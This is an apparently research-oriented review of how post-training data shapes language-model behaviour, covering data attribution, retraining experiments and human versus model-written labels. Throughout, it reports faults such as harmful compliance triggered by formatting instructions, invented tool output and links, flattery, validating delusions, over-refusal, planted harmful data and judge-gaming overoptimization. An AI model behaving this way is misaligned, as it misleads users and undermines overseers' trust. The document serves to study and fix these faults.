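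1. A judge model that doesn't know which fault is under investigation describes the answer in ten ways. A second judge, which does know, picks the three descriptions most responsible for the fault.
2. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
3. It looks up the prompts that go with those answers and counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions appears.
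4. It matches the descriptions of the faulty prompt to their nearest clusters. The one whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

Concealing the fault from the first judge prevents it from simply restating the complaint, for example by writing that the answer ignores instructions.

TURF finds training data that resembles the fault, which is corroborative attribution and doesn't show that the data caused it. TURF also doesn't adjust its counts for how common each cluster is in the whole mixture, so a feature that appears in many prompts of every kind could score highly without any special connection to the faulty answers.

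### Which other cases have retraining behind them?

Murray and colleagues found many other odd habits in Tülu 3, but the evidence for their origins varies:

| Habit | Suspected source | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Denies true claims about inventions | CoCoNot | retraining |
| Ends two-part math solutions with "I hope it is correct" | more than 100,000 math examples | retraining |
| Invents tool output when a math prompt contains LaTeX | NuminaMath | altered prompts |
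| Gives very short answers to some reasoning questions | data-extraction tasks | altered prompts |
| Writes code in reply to formal wording | a CodeAlpaca dataset | correlation |
| Claims that Ai2 made other developers' models | 220 prompts about the model's identity | correlation |

The phrase "I hope it is correct" appears in 93% of the training answers to two-part math problems. When Murray and colleagues removed it from all the training answers, the retrained model never used it. Adding examples without the phrase made the model use it less, so the model had learned roughly how often to use it.

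LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of NuminaMath's prompts but only 0.07% of those in the other math datasets. About 65% of NuminaMath's answers use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, so it sometimes makes up the results. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary math problems without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often and solved fewer problems. This shows that LaTeX triggers the use of sympy, but not that training on NuminaMath caused this behavior. Retraining the model with LaTeX removed from NuminaMath's prompts would test that while keeping the math problems.

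Rewriting 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks shortened the model's answers by 70% and lowered its accuracy by 14%. The same rewriting barely affected Qwen2 7B, which had different post-training data. This makes it more likely that Tülu 3's data caused the changes, though the two models differ in many other ways.

The evidence for the last two habits in the table is only a pattern in the data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the mixture, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset, so the word strongly signals that code will follow. The identity prompts are also a plausible source, because few other texts would teach a model to name Ai2 as a chatbot developer. But Murray and colleagues did not retrain the model without either set of examples. Several of the habits they measured survived DPO and reinforcement learning, so later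 training can't be relied on to remove them.

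## Does it matter whether people or models wrote the answers and the labels?

"Human data" can mean that people wrote the prompts, wrote the answers or chose between the answers. Few datasets are human in all three ways. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, one of the largest recent collections of human preferences, people chose between answers that models had written.

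| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Who chose between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | people | people | – |
| WildChat | people | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | – |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | Davinci-003 | – |
| HH-RLHF | people | Anthropic's models | people |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | people | 17 models | people |
| UltraFeedback | people and models | many models | GPT-4 |

Human-labeled and synthetic datasets usually differ in more than who labeled them. In the DPO experiments by Ivison and colleagues, UltraFeedback did better than HH-RLHF. GPT-4's labels may be part of the reason, but UltraFeedback's prompts are also more varied and its answers come from stronger models.

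### Prompts from people and from models

*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of human-written and synthetic prompts. The human prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of conversations with chatbots. The synthetic prompts came from Magpie, where a chat model received the text that normally comes before a user's message and then wrote the message itself.

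In two comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B models were trained on either human or synthetic prompts, with datasets of the same size and the same model answering both sets. GPT-4 then graded the trained models from 1 to 10. With 49,052 examples answered by Llama 3.1 405B, the model trained on human prompts scored 6.20 and the one trained on synthetic prompts scored 5.61. With 200,000 examples answered by Gemma 2 27B, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. Selection could explain part of the human prompts' advantage, because Ma and colleagues kept only the highest-rated examples from a pool of about 453,000. The Magpie data was also filtered, but perhaps less strictly.

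Changing the answers had a larger effect. Training on the human prompts with their original answers, written by various chatbots by mid-2023, gave a score of at most 4.15. Training on the same prompts with new answers from Llama 3.1 405B gave 6.82. Models wrote both sets of answers, so model-written answers can differ widely in quality.

### Answers from people and from models

In the first Tülu study, Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B once on a mixture of human-written datasets and once on a larger mixture that added datasets with answers by OpenAI's models. The larger mixture raised the average score from 39.2 to 45.2 and the AlpacaEval win rate from 35.0% to 56.5%.

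This comparison can't show that the models' answers were better than people's. The larger mixture kept all 250,000 human-written examples and added about 241,000 others, most with new prompts. About nine-tenths of the gain in the average came from AlpacaEval and the coding test HumanEval. The added data included a coding dataset, which the human mixture lacked, and answers by GPT-4, which also judged AlpacaEval. Human authorship doesn't explain the human mixture's low win rate either, because people also wrote Open Assistant's answers, and that dataset alone gave a higher win rate than either mixture. The many short academic answers in the human mixture are a more likely cause.

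Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, kept the questions the same and changed only the answers. They trained two models, now outdated, on 1,000 examples at a time:

| Training and test data | Model | Before training | Human answers | GPT-4 answers | Claude 3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
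| MATH (algebra) | Mistral 7B | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| MATH (algebra) | Llama 2 13B | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| ECQA (commonsense) | Mistral 7B | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| ECQA (commonsense) | Llama 2 13B | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |

Training on human-written solutions barely improved math scores, while training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised Mistral's GSM8K score by 18 points. Human answers also hurt other skills more. Mistral's GSM8K score was 41.3 before it was trained on explanations of commonsense questions. It fell to 25.8 with human explanations and rose to 46.2 with GPT-4's.

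One possible reason is that GPT-4 explains more. To test this, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the human algebra solutions step by step while keeping their style. Mistral scored 22.3 after training on the expanded solutions, which averaged 484 tokens, and 30.2 after training on GPT-4's own solutions, which averaged 329. Ren and colleagues argue that familiarity also matters, since before any training both models predicted text by other language models more easily than text by people. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because rewriting a solution can also make it clumsy or hard to follow.

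Human reference answers are sometimes too short to contain any reasoning, and in tests such as DROP, a reading test, they are often just a few words. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), Mistral scored 7.6 on GSM8K after training on DROP's reference answers and 54.2 after training on GPT-4o's answers to the same questions. The lower score probably reflects the format of the reference answers more than who wrote them. Models trained on the reference answers usually did slightly better on the task used for training.

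Model-written answers can also be longer than human-written ones. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), human answers from two forum sites average 104 and 126 words, while chat models' answers to the same prompts average 202 and 287.

Recent work suggests that which model wrote the text matters as much as whether a person or a model wrote it. Training a model on its own text seems to protect its existing skills, but isn't always best for teaching it new behavior. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 15,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, lowered its scores on some difficult math and coding tests, while training on 6,000 of its own revised solutions raised its average accuracy by 7.8%. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared training texts that had the same content but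 were written by either the model being trained or a teacher model. The model's own versions preserved more of its accuracy on GPQA, but the teacher's versions better instilled the intended traits, such as concern for animal welfare.

Human-written training data has a clearer advantage when the goal is to write like a person. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), both experts and ordinary readers preferred excerpts from models fine-tuned on high-quality books to excerpts by trained human writers. After fine-tuning, experts' preferences shifted toward the models much more than ordinary readers' did, possibly because the training removed clichés that experts recognized as machine-written.

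But a model can copy people's habits without their judgment. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes a model trained on feedback that people wrote on essays. The model asked questions in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of those in the training data, and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as people did.

### Changing only the labeler

Preference data allows a cleaner test, because a person and a model can label the same pairs. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) collected both kinds of label for answers written by a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B. Ivison and colleagues used the published datasets for DPO on Tülu 2 13B. Its average score went from 56.8 before DPO to 56.2 with the human labels and 56.9 with GPT-4's.

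This result is weak evidence about the labelers. The GPT-4 dataset has 19,465 pairs and the human dataset has 9,686, so training on GPT-4's labels took twice as many steps. AlpacaFarm set aside only 10,000 prompts for preference data, so the larger dataset must contain extra prompts or several pairs per prompt. Neither dataset changed the average by more than 0.6 points, perhaps because a stronger 13B model could learn little from a 7B model's answers.

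Dubois and colleagues' own experiment is more informative. They trained reward models on labels for the 10,000 prompts, used them for reinforcement learning, and had people compare the results with Davinci-003's answers to 805 requests:

| Labels used in training | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 44% |
| People | 55% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 50% |
| 13 simulated labelers, with 25% of labels flipped at random | 43% |

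The model trained on human labels beat the one trained on GPT-4's labels by 5 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. But the judges came from the same small group of crowdworkers as the labelers, so the model trained on human labels had learned its judges' preferences. A different group of judges might have found a smaller gap.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, between reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and a version that replaces the human labels with a model's (RLAIF). They had Google's PaLM 2 Large relabel existing pairs, then trained the smallest PaLM 2 model on either the human labels or the model's. People then judged the results.

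| | Summaries | Helpful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the dataset | 92,000 | over 40,000 | over 40,000 |
| PaLM 2's agreement with human labels | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy, human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy, PaLM 2 labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Final result, human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| Final result, PaLM 2 labels | 71% | 63% | 88% |

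(The final result is the win rate over the SFT model for the first two tasks and the share of harmless answers for the third. The SFT model's answers were harmless 64% of the time.)

PaLM 2's labels and human labels worked about equally well for summaries and helpful answers. In direct comparisons, people chose the model trained on PaLM 2's labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. On summaries, adjusting for length reduced both models' win rates against the SFT model, to 59% with PaLM 2's labels and 61% with human labels, but hardly changed the gap between them.

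Training on PaLM 2's labels produced more harmless answers, even though PaLM 2 disagreed with people on more than a quarter of the pairs. A labeler's agreement with people therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model trained on its labels will behave. Some of the gain in harmlessness could come from over-refusal.

The comparison involved slightly more than a change of labeler. PaLM 2's labels were probabilities, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other, which carry more information than a choice of one answer. Lee and colleagues also used a language model to help select the final version of each trained model, which may have favored the one trained on a language model's labels. These factors could matter for a gap of a few points but probably don't explain the 12-point difference in harmlessness.

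The ability of the labeler matters too. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with people 78.0% of the time, and the smallest 62.7%. In 56% of cases, the smallest model chose the answer in the same position after Lee and colleagues swapped the order, so they averaged its judgments over both orders. A model trained on its labels still beat the SFT model 68% of the time.

Which labels work better can depend on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) relabeled HH-RLHF with a probe that reads a model's internal activity. Four people then judged 250 pairs of answers. The original 50,000 labels worked better than the probe's with DPO, but worse with IPO, a related training method.

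### What newer human labels add

More than 6,400 people labeled the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. Labelers of science questions needed a relevant degree, and labelers of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair without help from language models.

The specialists agreed very closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues calculated this after keeping the three most similar judgments for each pair and discarding pairs on which even those differed widely. The figure therefore describes the cleaned dataset rather than how often specialists agree.

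They then trained reward models from Llama 3.3 70B on several preference datasets. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers regardless of style, the model trained on the full HelpSteer3-Preference dataset scored 78.5. The model trained on Skywork-Preference, which combines human and model labels, scored 73.6. The datasets also have different prompts and answers, so the labels may not explain the difference in scores.

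Parts of HelpSteer3-Preference differed by more than that. Training on only the code pairs gave 73.5, and on only the multilingual pairs, 82.4. The code labelers were told to consider comments and coding style, while RM-Bench rewards only correct code. This may be why the code pairs did worse than the science pairs even on RM-Bench's coding questions. Labelers' instructions can matter as much as whether the labelers are people.

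The best reward model on RM-Bench did not produce the best assistant. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with different reward models. Llama's score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, rose from 62.4 to 69.8 with the multilingual reward model and to 87.0 with one trained on the English pairs. Lee and colleagues similarly found that their human-labeled reward models were more accurate but did not produce better assistants.

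### Are model judges grading their own work?

If GPT-4 both labels the training data and judges the results, a model can score well by learning GPT-4's preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. They also criticize RewardBench because GPT-4 determined some of the benchmark's correct answers, which gives an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.

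In *AlpacaFarm*, when people supplied the labels and judged the results, pushing the reward higher raised the model's win rate at first and then lowered it. When GPT-4 did both jobs, the decline disappeared. A developer relying on GPT-4 would have wrongly concluded that much more optimization was safe. Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the greater variability of human labels, but a judge that shares the labeler's preferences would also tend to miss the decline.

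Favoritism toward related models doesn't explain every disagreement between people and model judges. Dubois and colleagues' simulated judges, which ran on OpenAI models, gave ChatGPT a win rate of 61.4%, while people gave it 52.9%. But the simulated judges gave Davinci-001, an older OpenAI model, a win rate of 24.4%, while people gave it 32.5%. The simulated judges may have been more sensitive than people to differences in quality, or to features that newer models share, such as longer answers.

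*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small comparison of model and human judges. A majority of the four model judges preferred the trained model's answers in 63.3% of cases and the original model's in 13.3%. A majority of the human judges preferred the trained model's answers in 50.7% of cases and the original model's in 8.7%. People declared more ties, but when they chose, they favored the trained model about as strongly as the model judges did.

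The best way to answer the circularity objection is to have people judge the final models. When Lee and colleagues did this, models trained with PaLM 2's labels did as well as those trained with human labels on two tasks and better on the third. Model labels can therefore produce improvements that people notice. But a higher score from GPT-4 is weak evidence that GPT-4's labels are better than human ones.

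### Random errors and shared biases

Human labels are an imperfect standard because people often disagree with each other. In *AlpacaFarm*, a single person agreed with the majority of three others on only 66% of pairs, and the simulated judges agreed with that majority on 65%. For the summaries that Lee and colleagues used, earlier researchers estimated agreement between people at 73–77%. PaLM 2's 78% is not directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the human labeler was confident.

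Equal agreement rates can hide different kinds of error. Suppose a careful labeler would prefer answer A with probability $p$, and a proportion $\rho$ of labels flip at random. The recorded preference for A becomes

$$p' = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,p$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.25$, A still wins 65% of the time. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, random errors weaken the preference but don't reverse it. More data can compensate, but at a 25% error rate, detecting a small preference takes roughly four times as many labels. This may be one reason the model trained on noisy simulated labels did so poorly in *AlpacaFarm*.

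Now suppose a labeler is wrong on 25% of pairs because it always chooses the answer with a list. Its overall accuracy is the same, but more labels only reinforce the mistake. Real model labelers can have this problem. *ABC-Align* (2026) tested a model whose disagreements with people were concentrated on the style of the answers. Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can amplify biases that a model passes on through its labels.

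People share biases too. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people sometimes prefer assertive or grammatical answers to truthful ones. Chatbot Arena's voters preferred unsafe answers often enough to make a model less safe. Hiring more labelers from the same group would not correct either problem.

Written instructions can partly change a model's preferences. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o derive a short list of principles from 65 labeled pairs and then use the list to label new pairs. When they reversed all the human labels, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time by default and 66% of the time with the principles. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same list. Describing a dataset as having "GPT-4 labels" is therefore incomplete without the instructions GPT-4 received.

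### Dividing the labels between people and models

Combining human and model labels doesn't necessarily help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human and PaLM 2 labels for the same summary dataset. The resulting assistant beat the SFT model 71% of the time, while one trained with human labels alone beat it 74% of the time, a difference small enough to be noise. PaLM 2 labeled pairs that already had human labels, so the experiment didn't test the more practical option of using a cheap model to label additional pairs.

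That option requires correcting for the model's bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a set of human labels to correct the model's labels and reports better results than mixing the two. *ABC-Align* takes a similar approach with human labels for only 1–10% of the pairs. However, most of its tests simulate the model's labels by flipping 5–20% of human labels at random, and random errors are easier to correct than systematic bias.

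In 2024, Lester James Miranda and colleagues proposed a different solution, a router that assigns each preference pair to either people or a model for labeling. This could save a lot of money, since Lee and colleagues estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. But if the router sends only difficult pairs to people, comparing the human-labeled and model-labeled pairs would mix the effect of the labeler with the effect of difficulty. Measuring the labeler's effect would require assigning some pairs at random.

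## Can a behavior be traced to its sources without retraining for each one?

Measuring leave-one-out effects takes a new training run for every source. Attribution scores avoid this by using existing models to estimate how much each training example contributes to a behavior. Adding up the scores within each source suggests which sources might be responsible. Researchers have confirmed some of these by retraining, but a high score alone doesn't show that a source caused the behavior.

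### From example scores to source scores

An influence function estimates how a behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use this standard form for the score of an example $z$:

$$I(z) = -\nabla \phi(\theta)^{T} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\phi$ measures the behavior, for example as the log-probability of a particular harmful answer, and $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on $z$. Training on $z$ moves the weights $\theta$ roughly in the direction $-\nabla L$. The score is positive if this movement increases $\phi$. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss over all the training data, and its inverse shrinks movements that would quickly raise the loss on other examples.

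For a model with billions of weights, $H$ is far too large to calculate exactly, so some methods approximate it and others drop it. Without $H$, the score is the similarity between two gradients. It is high if training on $z$ would move the weights in the same direction as training on the behavior.

A source's score is the sum of its examples' scores. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Matlin and Chakraborty added up influence estimates this way to see which kinds of pretraining text had shaped a model's social reasoning.

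The average score helps a developer decide where to look for individual examples to edit. Suppose one source has 100,000 examples with an average score of 0.01, and another has 5,000 with an average of 0.1. Removing the first should change the behavior more, because its total score is larger (1,000 against 500). But the second has more influence per example, so it is the better place to start looking for examples to edit.

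Adding scores assumes that examples don't interact. For the two overlapping safety datasets in the earlier worked example, even perfect influence estimates would add up to only about two points, although deleting both datasets would cause a 23-point drop.

### Three rankings of the same data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026) compared three kinds of score on a fault that arose naturally in OLMo 2 7B, an Ai2 model from late 2024. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it complied with many of them, but only when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The fault was stronger in the 32B model.

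Their own method compares activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text:

1. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and Xiao and Aranguri added one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept the 150 requests that produced a harmful answer only from the DPO model and only with the formatting instructions.
2. For each of these, they ran the SFT model over both models' answers and averaged its activations over the tokens of each answer. They subtracted the average for the SFT model's answer from the average for the DPO model's answer. The mean of the 150 differences is the behavior vector $b$.
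3. For each training pair, they subtracted the average activations of the rejected answer from those of the chosen one, which gives the pair's vector $d_i$.
4. They scored each pair by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

In symbols, with $\bar a(x,y)$ for the average activations on answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\big[\bar a(x_j, y_j^{\text{DPO}}) - \bar a(x_j, y_j^{\text{SFT}})\big], \qquad d_i = \bar a(x_i, y_{c,i}) - \bar a(x_i, y_{r,i}), \qquad s_i = \frac{b \cdot d_i}{\|b\|\,\|d_i\|}$$

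A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. In the five highest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer refused and the rejected one complied. To check the vector itself, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests, but again only when they included a formatting instruction.

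The second method measured gradient similarity by adapting LESS, a technique for selecting SFT data, to DPO. It trained a small set of add-on weights on 5% of the pairs, then calculated the gradient of the DPO loss for every pair and compressed it to 8,192 numbers. It compared each compressed gradient with those of 150 target pairs in which a harmful answer was chosen over a harmless one, and averaged the similarity scores over several checkpoints.

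The third method used GPT-5-mini as a judge to rate the toxicity of every answer from 0 to 100. A pair's score was the chosen answer's rating minus the rejected answer's. Adding instruction following to the judge's criteria made no significant difference. TURF, which Murray and colleagues used on Tülu 3, also relies on language models but matches descriptions of answers instead of rating them.

### What happened after retraining

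Xiao and Aranguri then changed the preference data, repeated DPO from the SFT model, and tested the result on 120 real users' requests that combined harm with a formatting instruction. The largest reductions were:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation scores | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
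| Remove all pairs with an answer by any of four models | 84% |

When 30,000 pairs were removed, activation scores reduced the fault more than either of the other rankings, but the judge and the gradient method did better with the smallest removal. The best method therefore depends on how much data a developer is willing to remove.

The last row of the table shows attribution to sources, where each source is one of the 20 models that wrote the answers. Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each model's chosen answers appeared in the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs, and removed the four models with the highest shares. The 84% reduction isn't directly comparable with the 63%, because removing four models probably removed far more data. If all 20 models contributed equally, about 37% of pairs would include an answer by at least one of the four, compared with 8% in the first row.

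It is also unclear whether those four models are the source of the behavior. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the models with four kinds of score, and each score produced a different set of four. The most successful set came from a variant of the activation score that compares a training pair with each of the 150 differences separately and keeps the best match.

The side effects were small. Removing pairs left math and instruction-following scores about the same, while swapping labels slightly lowered the math score. Both changes slightly increased over-refusal.

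Scoring all the pairs on one H100 GPU took about 12 hours (about $30) with activations and 128 hours (about $320) with gradients. The judge cost $500. These figures leave out the cost of finding the 150 requests, which both the activation and gradient methods need but the judge doesn't. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri had each model generate 200 answers to each of the 8,000 requests, 100 with formatting instructions and 100 without. GPT-5-mini then rated all 3.2 million answers, about four times as many as the judge rated in the training data. Activation scores are therefore clearly cheaper than gradients, but they are cheaper than a judge only if a developer can find suitable requests with less work.

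The case may also have been easy, because many training pairs openly rewarded compliance with harmful requests. Attribution did not help Blank and colleagues with Olmo 3's tendency to give in to objections, which almost never appears in the preference data.

### Scoring examples against a concept

An influence function based on one faulty answer can give high scores to examples that merely share its incidental content. In a case Kowal and colleagues describe, an answer encouraging violence also mentioned legal matters, and the method gave high scores to training examples about law and tax relief.

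Their alternative, Concept Influence, represents a trait as a vector $v$, a direction in the model's activations. It replaces the behavior $\phi$ in the formula with the strength of the activations along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With this change, the highest-scoring examples in the same case were about subjects such as criminality and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues also show that two scores that take much less compute are rough approximations of this one. If we drop $H$ and treat the activations as if training changed them directly, the score depends only on how far an example pushes the activations toward $v$. Projection difference estimates that push by comparing the training answer $y$ with the model's own answer $y'$. Vector filter estimates it without that comparison.

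| Method | Score | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | full formula, with one answer as the target | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | full formula, with $v$ as the target | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | $v \cdot [a(x,y) - a(x,y')]$ | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | $v \cdot a(x,y)$ | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two methods don't include calculating the inverse of $H$, so the real gap is larger. Vector filter is the fastest because the model doesn't have to generate any answers. But it can score an example highly even if the model would already have answered the same way, and training on such an example changes little.

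To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues used four datasets that were half ordinary and half flawed. The flaws were extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in math solutions. Training on narrow flaws like these can make a model malicious in general. To measure this, they had a judge model rate answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on each dataset, ranked the examples by score, and retrained without the highest-scoring ones.

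Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The lower-compute scores also beat them on opinions and medical advice, where the flawed examples resemble the trait. On math mistakes, vector filter sometimes failed completely. Wrong sums don't resemble evil, so a method based on resemblance can miss them even if training on them affects the trait.

Ordinary examples can also hide the effect of flawed ones. Training on all the insecure-code data gave an evil rating of about 1, while training on only the most influential examples gave about 10. A developer who tested the whole dataset as a single source could have concluded that it was nearly harmless.

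Vector filter, the score that takes the least compute, did best on real post-training data. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on the English part of Open Assistant raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that vector filter ranked as safest also gave a conversation score of 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. Part of the reduction in the evil rating could come from training on less data, because the rating generally rose with the amount of data.

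### Predicting what DPO will strengthen

The methods so far need a known fault or trait to look for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, published in June 2026, Bhalla and colleagues instead examine the preference pairs before DPO and predict what the model will learn from them. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT on Olmo 3's instruction data, and the 259,922 pairs in Olmo 3 Instruct's preference mixture. Their main method has five steps:

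1. A sparse autoencoder breaks the SFT model's activations into about 65,000 features. For each answer, the researchers record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. They group features that tend to occur together into 814 clusters.
3. They sort the pairs into 512 groups according to the features that appear in either answer. This step ignores which answer was chosen, so a group about violence, for example, can contain pairs that reward refusing as well as pairs that reward complying.
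4. For each pair and feature cluster, they count the features that appear only in the chosen answer, subtract those that appear only in the rejected answer, and divide by the size of the cluster. They average this within each group of pairs and subtract the average for the rest of the data.
5. They discard any result that changes sign between two halves of the data.

A positive result predicts that DPO will strengthen those features in answers of that kind. Subtracting the average in step 4 matters because chosen answers may be longer and so contain more of almost every feature.

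Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by running DPO and having the models from before and after it answer prompts from the preference data. They measured how much each feature cluster changed and compared this with the predicted change. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). However, a few large changes, such as more formatting, can produce a high $R^2$ even if the method misses many rare ones. The prompts also came from the training data, so the test didn't measure how well the predictions hold for new kinds of request.

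Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate. A second version of the method starts with features of the prompt and looks for features that distinguish the chosen answers to such prompts from the rejected ones. Its $R^2$ was 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues suggest the accuracy was lower because a typical group of prompts makes up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, mentions only the 0.9 figure.

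Separate tests confirmed several specific predictions. The pairs seemed to reward compliance with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model did refuse fewer harmful requests. It also refused fewer harmless ones. The version that starts with prompts predicted four narrower changes, all of which occurred:

- more flattery in reply to confused questions about physics
- more willingness to write questionable fan fiction
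- better recognition of which benchmark a question came from
- more links in answers about sensitive topics, almost all of them invented

One group of preference pairs rewarded stories in which a character passes gas in a pond and the fish die. Ai2 points out that nobody would have thought to test for this, whereas researchers already knew to test for compliance with harmful requests.

Knowing which pairs encourage a behavior wasn't always enough to prevent it. Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to stop the four narrower changes, and only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. After they filtered out the matching fan-fiction pairs, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They found a much larger set of similar examples in the SFT data and suspect that DPO amplified what the model had learned from them. A score calculated only on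 the preference data would miss those examples.

Bhalla and colleagues also planted five traits in the training data, such as bringing up goblins in unrelated answers, and removed much of the traits' effect. They built the vectors for these traits from separate examples, so they already knew what to look for. The experiment is therefore a better test of their methods for removing a behavior than of their ability to discover one.

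### Predicting changes in values

A similar attempt to predict how training would change Olmo 3's values gave less conclusive results. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, an early abstract of the project, Sun, Conmy and Engels report a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes during DPO. But most of the actual change came from a lower tendency to refuse, so they think their method probably detected that one tendency rather than many separate values.

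The fuller account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, tests more models and calls the results "somewhat inconclusive". The researchers built a vector for each of 265 values from example answers. Like Xiao and Aranguri, they represented each preference pair by the activations for the chosen answer minus those for the rejected one. For SFT examples, they used the activations for the training answer minus those for the model's own answer. The average match between a dataset and each value's vector predicted how the changes would rank, but not how large they would be.

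Most of the predictions were better than chance, but the ones for Olmo 3's two SFT stages and the HH-Harmless pairs failed. The method wrongly predicted that the HH-Harmless pairs would make the model safer, because it compared their chosen answers only with the rejected ones and not with the model's own, safer answers.

For SFT, comparing text embeddings of the answers worked better than using activations. For a dataset of buggy code, however, only activations gave a useful prediction. The code looked harmless as text, but training on it weakened some of the model's safety-related values.

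A random 1% of a dataset was enough to make nearly the same predictions as the whole. This suggests that the influence on values was spread thinly across the data, so there may be no small set of examples responsible for it. The average doesn't capture everything, though, because when the model was trained only on the half of a dataset that opposed its overall effect, its values changed less and in less predictable ways.

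The study also objects to attribution more generally, because every behavior has a highest-scoring training example, whether or not that example explains anything. After DPO, for instance, Olmo 3 began to validate users' delusions. The highest-scoring preference pair for this behavior favored compliance over refusal, and the lowest-scoring pair favored refusal. The first pair seems to explain the change, but the scores don't show why the model learned from it and not from the second.

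Xiao and Aranguri found the same pattern when they grouped random training pairs by how well they matched changes in the model's answers. One group rewarded compliance with harmful requests and another rewarded refusal, yet the model became more compliant. Explaining this increase requires knowing the combined effect of all the pairs, which the prediction studies are meant to estimate.

### What only retraining can settle

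Attribution methods often look most accurate when researchers plant the harmful data themselves. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, mixed harmful examples into ordinary instruction data and then tried to find them. Their method compares activations and their gradients. In all three models they tested, at least 98% of the 100 examples it scored highest were planted, compared with 43–56% for LESS and 6–23% for influence functions.

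But planted examples can be easy to recognize because they closely resemble each other and are very different from the rest of the data. Finding them also doesn't show how much each one changed the model. Results can be much worse in natural mixtures. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that removing high-scoring Olmo data mostly worked no better than removing random data.

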